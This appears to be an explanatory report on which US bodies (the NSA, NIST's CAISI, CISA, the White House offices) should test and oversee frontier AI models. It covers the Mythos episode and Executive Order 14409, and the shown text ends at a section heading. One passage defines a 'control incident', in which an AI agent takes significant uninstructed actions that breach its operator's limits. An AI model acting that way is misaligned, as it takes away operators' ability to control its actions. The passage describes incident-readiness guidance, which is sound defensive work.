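# Should security agencies or standards bodies oversee AI models?

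## What overseeing an AI model involves and which bodies could do it

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what a powerful AI model can do and acting on the findings. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No single agency in the United States has this job. Officials, companies and legislators disagree about whether to give it to the security agencies or to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a small AI testing center, CAISI. The main candidate among the security agencies is the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks.

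Anthropic's Mythos model made the question urgent. It can find software flaws that the software's makers do not know about, which could help banks repair their systems but also help criminals break into them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public for this reason, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). US media reported that the NSA, a spy agency, had obtained access and was testing it. CAISI, a measurement agency, seems to have tested it too, days before the government restricted access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The decision to restrict it, however, came out of a struggle among cabinet secretaries and White House advisers.

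### Six tasks

To say that an agency "oversees" a model like Mythos can mean any of six things.

1. Measuring capability. Testers run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For Mythos they might hand the model a piece of software, let it work for some hours, and count the flaws it finds and the working attacks it builds from them. Other dangers need other tests. The company Scale, for example, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models) that FedScoop described in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

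2. Writing test methods and standards. Two competent teams can get quite different scores from one model because one of them allowed more time, better tools or more attempts. A written method settles those choices in advance. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft method for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help.

3. Setting a threshold. Somebody has to decide which score is high enough to call for special handling. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, the NSA director decides this for cyber capabilities, and a model over the line becomes a "covered frontier model".

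4. Deciding on release. This covers whether the developer may offer the model at all, when, and to whom first. The order leaves the decision with developers and disclaims any compulsory license.

5. Telling the public. An agency can publish its methods, its results, both or neither. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, Transformer reported, yet the center has gone on issuing draft methods.

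6. Responding to incidents. Here the question is who acts when a model causes harm or slips out of its operator's control. Slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal report to a designated authority. Containing the damage is a further job again.

One body can do several of these tasks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national safety standards. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), contrasted this arrangement with the government's handling of AI. But one body doesn't have to do all the tasks, and agencies already split one of them.

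Incident response is one example. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA's AI center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks, jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning models that carry out actions on their own. The three agencies also named a new kind of event, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An event does not count if an attacker tricks the agent with planted text, because somebody did instruct the action. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explained that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an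 ordinary cybersecurity incident. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guide to take account of AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This applies task two to task six, since NIST writes the guidance and others respond to the incidents.

Many arguments about who should oversee AI run these tasks together. OpenAI and others want a civilian agency to be in charge of evaluation, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs. Someone who agrees with them about evaluation could still want the NSA director to set the cyber threshold, reasoning that it depends on what foreign hackers can already do. Transformer's complaint that the White House has "sidelined" CAISI concerns a different task. Transformer also reports that the center kept testing models as before,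 but that nobody in the government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to heed the results. A larger budget would improve CAISI's measurements without giving it a say over whether models are released.

But splitting the tasks makes the other bodies depend on the one that does the measuring. A body that sets a threshold needs the detailed measurements, and one that informs the public can publish only what the measuring body is free to share.

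### The candidate bodies

Five kinds of public body come up in this debate. An intelligence agency collects secrets, mostly foreign ones. A civilian cyber agency defends networks. A White House policy office advises the president and coordinates departments. A standards body works out how to measure things and publishes methods that companies adopt voluntarily. A regulator makes rules that private companies must obey and penalizes those that break them.

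The NSA is an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. According to the NSA's *Operating Under Legal Authorities*, it operates mainly under Executive Order 12333, which covers signals intelligence (what the agency learns from intercepted communications), and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which governs collection inside the United States under the supervision of a special court. A presidential memorandum also makes the NSA the security manager for the government's classified and military networks. The agency publishes security advice, but most of its work is secret because its methods require secrecy. An archived NSA page describes collection "including through clandestine means".

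The NSA's AI unit began as the AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in September 2023 as a way to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry, Breaking Defense reported. It is now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and the NSA's page for it lists the same two fields of work. Neither description mentions judging commercial models before their public release, so the director's new power to label such models goes well beyond the center's original purpose.

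The Director of National Intelligence ranks above the NSA on intelligence matters, heading all the US intelligence agencies and serving as the president's chief adviser on intelligence. The U.S. Code establishes the post and the *Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, which coordinates the agencies and, like them, works largely in secret. The office's part in AI grew in October 2026, when President Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The Financial Express profile *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a lawyer and former financial regulator who has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The task force will also review how companies report AI incidents to the government, according to the Cybernews article *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates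 in AI*. The task force is a coordinating and reporting body, and nobody has given it a testing laboratory.

The National Cyber Director heads a small policy office in the White House. Under the U.S. Code's section *National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and needs the Senate's confirmation, but may not direct an intelligence activity or a military operation. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, concluded that the post carries no significant legal authority apart from the president's own. But because the Senate confirms the director, the president can delegate powers to this official that most White House aides cannot lawfully receive. The office could therefore gain power over AI models without a new act of Congress, so far as the president has such power to give. DeBacker also found that the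 office is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request a federal agency's records.

Congress created CISA, the civilian cyber agency, within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. It runs cyber defense for most of the civilian federal government and, according to Horizon's guide, coordinates security guidance across 16 critical infrastructure sectors. CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies but not to AI companies. Much of its output is public because small hospitals and water utilities have to be able to read it.

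NIST, founded in 1901, is part of the Commerce Department. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks and has shaped encryption standards, as The National noted in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). It usually works very openly for a government agency, publishing drafts, inviting comments from anyone, and then revising.

CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, has had three names, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as SSTI reported, made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change probably follows from an order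 of 29 September for agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which STL.News described in *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The "oversight body" in The National's headline is a separate consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that advises NIST on measurement but doesn't oversee anyone. It had about 280 members at its height, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

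According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and making biological or chemical weapons. It also coordinates with the defense department and the intelligence agencies. Unusually for a neutral tester, its mission also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

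CAISI's legal basis is weak because its duties rest on executive decisions. As of June 2026, a bill to write the center into law had passed only the House Science Committee, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move would bring CAISI, a civilian standards body, under closer presidential control.

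Neither the NSA nor NIST regulates commercial products. The NSA can set security requirements for the government's own sensitive networks, and NIST can publish a standard, but neither can order a company to withdraw a chatbot from sale. The closest thing to a regulator in the Mythos affair was the Bureau of Industry and Security, which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. It administers export controls, which are legally binding, but Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a product is safe at home.

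### Classification and clearance

Information is classified when an authorized official decides that its disclosure could damage national security. The United States uses three levels of classification (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how severe the damage would be. DeBacker noted that Congress did not give the National Cyber Director the authority to classify information, though the president could grant it.

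A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with classified information up to a given level. Within that level, holders may see only the information they need for their work. If the government classifies a test of an AI model, even an engineer who built the model cannot see the questions or the score without a clearance, unless officials approve a version for sharing. Executive Order 14409 allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

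The need for classified testing does not by itself favor the NSA, because civilian staff can hold clearances. Horizon's guide names the Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified AI tests.

National security is only one reason to keep a test secret. A company that lends the government an unreleased model will want its trade secrets protected. Testers, including those with no security mission, often hide their questions from developers because the score of a model that has trained on the answers mostly reflects memorization. Neither of these reasons requires a system of security clearances, since a civilian laboratory can keep its test questions secret and still publish the results.

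### Four tests

To suit a task, a body first needs testers with the skill to bring out a model's full abilities, the computers to run it, access to unreleased versions, and an understanding of the danger in question. For hacking, that understanding includes knowing what real attackers do. For chemical weapons, testers need to know chemistry, so an expert in computer intrusion would be of little help.

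An oversight body is open to the extent that outsiders can see how it tested a model and what it found, so that they can catch its mistakes. An agency can be partly open by publishing its method but withholding the results, or by publishing its conclusion but withholding a detail that would help an attacker.

An overseer should also have no conflicting aims that would lead it to prefer one answer over another. Neither side of the American debate easily meets this standard. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in software, and Mythos finds such flaws. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reported that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of it for that reason.

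The last test is whether the body is answerable to someone else, such as a court, a committee of Congress, an inspector general or the developer, who can demand its reasons and correct its errors. This matters much more for an official who sets the threshold or holds up a release than for a laboratory that only reports a score. Other laboratories can repeat that laboratory's work. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA director has labeled its model wrongly cannot sue under the order to have the label removed.

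## How the dispute arose in the United States

Until 2026, policymakers in Washington argued mostly about how much the government should ask of AI companies. The choice of agency mattered less because the Commerce Department housed the main testing center under both President Biden and President Trump. Anthropic's Mythos model had senior officials fighting over that choice within weeks.

### From safety institute to standards center

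Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they were building advanced models and to share their test results with the Commerce Department, according to a Washington Post story largely reproduced in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides*. The order also established NIST's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In 2024 the institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a presidential memorandum assigned some classified testing to security agencies.

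These agreements were voluntary, and they stayed in effect after the order was repealed. According to The National, the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The repeal ended the duty to report, but the testing continued.

When the administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, people expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) fit that expectation. Under the plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and CAISI was to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them where appropriate.

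The work changed less than the vocabulary. CAISI published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, as the plan suggested, but it also kept testing American models. NIST's consortium of outside organizations dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, but one of its six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop.

### The shock of Mythos

The administration was already quarreling with Anthropic when Mythos appeared in April 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House at one point considered an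 order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely.

Mythos made that hard to sustain. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly fixed about 270 bugs it had found with help from Mythos and other models. Agencies began testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's dispute with its maker, and the White House started to repair relations with the company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber raised similar alarm, so officials couldn't treat the matter as a problem with one company. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) notes that some cybersecurity experts thought the panic premature, but several senior officials disagreed.

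Nobody was clearly in charge of the response. David Sacks, who had directed AI policy from the White House, had stepped down in late March. The administration had also cut CISA's funding and staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, intervened because of the danger to banks. He took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

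The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had a better formal claim to lead, but his office has only 85 employees. Frazier argued that the office's influence depends on how close the director is to the president. Bessent reportedly thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

### The fight over who should test

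On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had agreements with five leading developers. The new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or absent safeguards, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. The agreements also provided for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government could take part. CAISI was therefore already doing some of the security work that its critics wanted to give to other bodies.

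Three days later the center took the announcement down. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by the following Monday the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. The Washington Post attributed the removal to sensitivity within the White House but did not report that anyone had canceled the agreements.

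The White House sent contradictory signals that week. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested testing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs, and releasing them only after they were proven safe. The proposal would have made approval compulsory, which alarmed the industry. Within hours Wiles wrote on X that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

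On 11 May, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku explained the confusion in the Post. Their article, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, described an administration "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One source called the dispute a "knife fight". Cairncross's office had proposed the plan, which called for a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

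The case for such a center rested on expertise and the kind of danger Mythos posed. Intelligence agencies employ people who break into computer systems for a living and track what foreign hackers can do. The Post added that moving the tests there could bring closer scrutiny of security risks, because the Commerce Department under Trump had taken an industry-friendly approach. Some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere also wanted to make testing mandatory.

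Commerce officials replied that the proposal would duplicate what they already had. Some argued that CAISI was the better place for testing because it had built a robust evaluation system and hired AI experts with advanced degrees. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* also attributes to them, without identifying a source, the arguments that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies ran the tests and that other countries would view the testing as a weapon. The argument about cooperation has some force, because CAISI obtains unreleased models only when developers agree to hand them over.

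The dispute was about both which agency should test AI models and whether companies should have to submit to testing. Either Commerce or an intelligence agency could in principle run voluntary or compulsory tests. But some supporters of the intelligence agencies also favored compulsory testing, so a company that feared a licensing system had reason to prefer Commerce, whatever it thought of CAISI's testers.

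Outside the administration, people looked for a middle position. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). The NSA could have that access without controlling the evaluation. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, agreed that the government should draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge but argued that they shouldn't control the whole assessment, since they are not the natural experts on, for instance, a model's help with biological weapons. This seems right, but it leaves open who would combine the results and decide what they meant.

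### Sacks and the fear of delay

A group around Sacks cared less about which agency did the testing than about whether testing would slow releases. Sacks had left the White House staff but still advised the president as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued the same approach in the White House, according to Axios. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also lobbied against the planned executive order. Both were developing advanced models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

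According to Gizmodo's summary of Politico's reporting, Sacks argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow American developers and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. The first argument relied partly on CAISI's agreements with leading developers as evidence that no new process was needed.

Other Trump supporters took the opposite view. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of the president, and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to require tests of advanced models. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, saw this as a sign of deep suspicion of Silicon Valley within Trump's movement. Trump disliked regulation but had allies on both sides of the dispute, which therefore did not follow party lines.

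### The order that Trump shelved and then signed

Reports about the order on AI and cybersecurity differed on how long the government would have access to a model before its release. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a voluntary framework under which developers would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Under the draft that Gizmodo later published in full, developers could give the government access for "up to 90 days" before releasing a model to other trusted partners, meaning organizations chosen for early use. The public would presumably wait longer.

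Gizmodo's text of the draft also already gave the intelligence side control of the cyber threshold. It left the labeling of covered frontier models to the NSA director, as the signed order does. It gave the director of NIST only a consulting role in designing the process, and did not require the NSA director to consult NIST's director on each designation. The draft did not mention CAISI, although The Next Web reported that it would have given the center a formal mandate. It also did not create the new evaluation center that the intelligence side had asked for under the Director of National Intelligence.

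The Treasury was also to lead a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. A technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had, since CISA and NIST normally led such work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the choice may have reflected Bessent's personal influence over the policy.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on Thursday 21 May, and the White House had invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all spoken to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Frazier wrote that neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone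 the order.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Some reports said the reason was that too few chief executives could attend the photo opportunity. Both accounts could be true, but Trump's words and several sources support the lobbying explanation.

Opponents of the 90-day window feared it would be burdensome. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order about as mild as a serious response could be, but conceded that a participating company would ship later than one that stayed out. They also doubted whether CAISI had the resources for the work. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had pointed out that six models had recently come out in three months. If all six had qualified and their developers had used the whole window, the government would have had about six models under review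 at a time. A 30-day window would reduce that to about two. An industry source also told Axios that a long period of government access might stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409. Lennett (2026) compared the versions in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found that the period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. The signed text, on the White House's page *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still sets the period at "up to" 30 days, so a developer may offer less. No official explained the cut, but it fits Sacks's complaint about delay. The cut did little to ease the fear that the arrangement would gradually become compulsory, since the May draft had already disclaimed any mandatory license.

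Critics attacked the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders called it voluntary and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, saw it as a victory for the "military-industrial complex" and doubted that companies would really be free to refuse.

Events soon gave Thierer's doubt some support, though the pressure came from the Commerce Department and the White House rather than the NSA. Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages. For companies that feared delay, oversight by Commerce had proved no safer than oversight by the intelligence agencies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's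 tech allies* (2026) reported Sacks's warning that the country would abandon its strategy of innovation "at our peril".

The same Axios article contained evidence for and against Sacks's argument. Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American models on cybersecurity, so holding back an American model might not deny attackers much. But investors and executives complained about improvised decisions and asked for clear rules. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had similarly called the alternative to a settled process "opaque and essentially lawless" when discussing the shelved draft.

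CAISI's position meanwhile weakened. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reported halt to CAISI's publications, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director in April, resigned three months later and that the Commerce Department gave no reason.

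### The Super Intelligence Force

By autumn Trump wanted a single group to coordinate AI policy. On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House, and several companies signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of their work. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence in August. Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" in September and rejected calls for a pause, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), an NPR story.

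Clayton's appointment put an intelligence official at the head of AI policy, but he shares leadership of the group with three officials from other parts of government: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described their task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

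*US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, in the Hindustan Times, relays details of the group's charter obtained by the Wall Street Journal. The group must study risks, review incident reporting, and recommend ways for the government to strengthen its response under existing powers. Officials told the Journal that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. Members include Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Sacks takes part from outside the government. The charter allows the group to continue beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency, so it does not settle who will do this work permanently.

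*US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reported that the group held its first meeting on 15 October and divided up the work. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other failures. Kupor is responsible for critical infrastructure, and Ferguson for law enforcement and responsibility. Sacks, a leading opponent of delayed releases, heads the study of risk, so he will shape the group's account of the dangers that might justify delay.

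Enforcement stays with civilian bodies for now. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Gold (2026) likewise found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group was focusing on existing law and that Clayton was getting mostly good reviews in Washington. Kupor wanted the government to do more than take companies at their word. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check the results.

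Commerce's control of CAISI also weakened that month. CNA reported that a White House official cited coordination problems with the department as the reason for the planned transfer of three CAISI officials. A senior Commerce official, however, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the center jointly with the department. If so, Lutnick made the offer at about the time Mythos appeared, before the quarrel over testing became public.

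Clayton gained more authority in November. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross as National Cyber Director and made Clayton acting director until the Senate confirms her, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). Clayton, who heads the intelligence agencies, thus temporarily runs the office that had proposed moving AI evaluation into his organization. The three CAISI officials were to report partly to the National Cyber Director, so if the move went ahead as planned, Clayton also gained some control over them.

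The group's first deadlines concern private auditors, who would not come from the NSA or NIST. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, also from Reuters, reported that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees meet to review compliance with the accord. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due about two weeks later if the 120 days run from the first meeting.

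## Who labels a model and who can stop its release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 is the government's standing procedure for powerful models, whatever the Super Intelligence Force recommends. It lets the NSA director label a model but doesn't let anyone stop its release. Yet within a month of the signing, officials had held back two companies' models, using legal powers and informal pressure that the order did not change.

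### The terms of the order

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for benchmarking what AI models can do in cyber operations. The three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, whose role is still only advisory, as in the May draft. Classifying the process presumably keeps attackers from learning from the benchmark questions.

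The process must include a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the defense department. Neither the Treasury nor NIST is on this list. The wording is a little unclear. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order doesn't name who decides whether a particular model meets it. The usual reading, as in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), is that the director decides which models qualify.

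The rest of the procedure is voluntary for developers. They can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model "to other trusted partners". They can also help officials choose the trusted partners that will get it early.

The 30 days of access end when the trusted partners receive the model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly states. The public may wait longer, because the executive order sets no length for the partners' access. Many reports wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* described access for 30 days "prior to publication", and Forlini (2026) made the same mistake in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model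 evaluation framework*.

Matthew Ferren argued that the order's sequence is meant to give defenders the new tool before attackers get it, so that they can fix their systems first. But in his half of Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, he is doubtful about how much this will achieve, because finding flaws is often the easy part, and school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes they already have.

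Two clauses limit the order's legal force. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limit applies only to section 3, not to other laws. Section 5 also preserves agencies' existing statutory authority, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the ban on licensing "does not speak to export controls".

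Section 5(c) keeps anyone from enforcing the order in court. This covers the order's promise not to require licenses, so a company can't sue based on that promise alone.

### One model from start to finish

Suppose that a company called Larkfield is finishing a model called Heron, which is very good at breaking into computers. Both are invented.

Larkfield can ask the government whether Heron is likely to qualify. It may also keep quiet, and then the NSA has nothing to test, since only the developer can see what an unreleased model does. If Larkfield asks, the NSA will need some access to Heron to run the benchmark. The order doesn't explain how the agency would get it, because the 30 days of access it describes are for models that already have the label.

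The NSA director then decides without needing Larkfield's consent. Officials may withhold the assessment from the company if they consider sharing it inappropriate, and the order contains no procedure for appeal.

Once the model is labelled, Larkfield again decides what to do. It might give the government access on 1 March, on agreed terms about secrecy and intellectual property, and plan to supply trusted partners on 31 March. That would give the government 30 days with the model before the partners receive it, but Larkfield could offer ten days or none. Larkfield and officials choose the partners together, and these could include some banks and a power company. CISA has a separate instruction to help smaller bodies, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate.

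Larkfield releases Heron to the public on 1 May, 61 days after the government first had it. Someone who thought the 30 days ended at public release would have expected that release on 31 March. Even if the NSA director thinks the release is reckless, section 3 contains no power to forbid it.

Labeling is the only one of these steps that doesn't require Larkfield's agreement, and Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected to it. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. He reads the order correctly, but in practice a developer can delay the label by keeping an unreleased model away from the NSA. The label would then have to wait until Heron went on sale and the agency could buy access like any other customer.

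The order attaches no duty to the label, so a company that declines the program can still sell a labeled model as before. Any consequences would come from other officials. Wilson Sonsini considered a labeled model "a strong candidate" for export controls. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* added that the government can use its purchasing and research money as leverage, which may leave leading developers with little commercial choice. That weakens the other half of Koopman's contrast, because a company that wants federal contracts may not feel free to decline the program, even though declining is legal.

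### The framework that nobody outside can read

The order left the practical details to a voluntary framework, which the agencies completed by the August deadline. The framework isn't classified, but the White House has kept it from the public. One official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

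Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, few employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who opens it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. It is unclear how this fits with the NSA director's power over the label.

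Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes sense for testing, because an early version can differ a good deal from the finished product, but it leaves less time for the review before release. Sacks had welcomed the shorter window because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". That is true only if the review runs alongside work the company would be doing anyway, and a nearly finished model has less of that work left.

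The framework excludes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, and rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. This exempts the releases that are hardest to reverse from review, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A developer can still withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June. The exclusion also qualifies Koopman's point, since a company could apparently avoid the label by publishing its model's weights. The order itself contains no such exception and refers simply to "AI models".

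It is also unclear who the trusted partners will be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that people outside the process did not know whether any foreign government would qualify. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would classify models as risks and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

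There is little sign that any company has used the framework. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models" and that many conversations with developers were under way. He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system, and Defense One could not confirm that the program was fully operating. Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but it announced this on 21 July, before the framework existed. But Ferren expected companies to take part, if only to head off stricter rules, and a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the system depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

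### How Commerce took two models off the market

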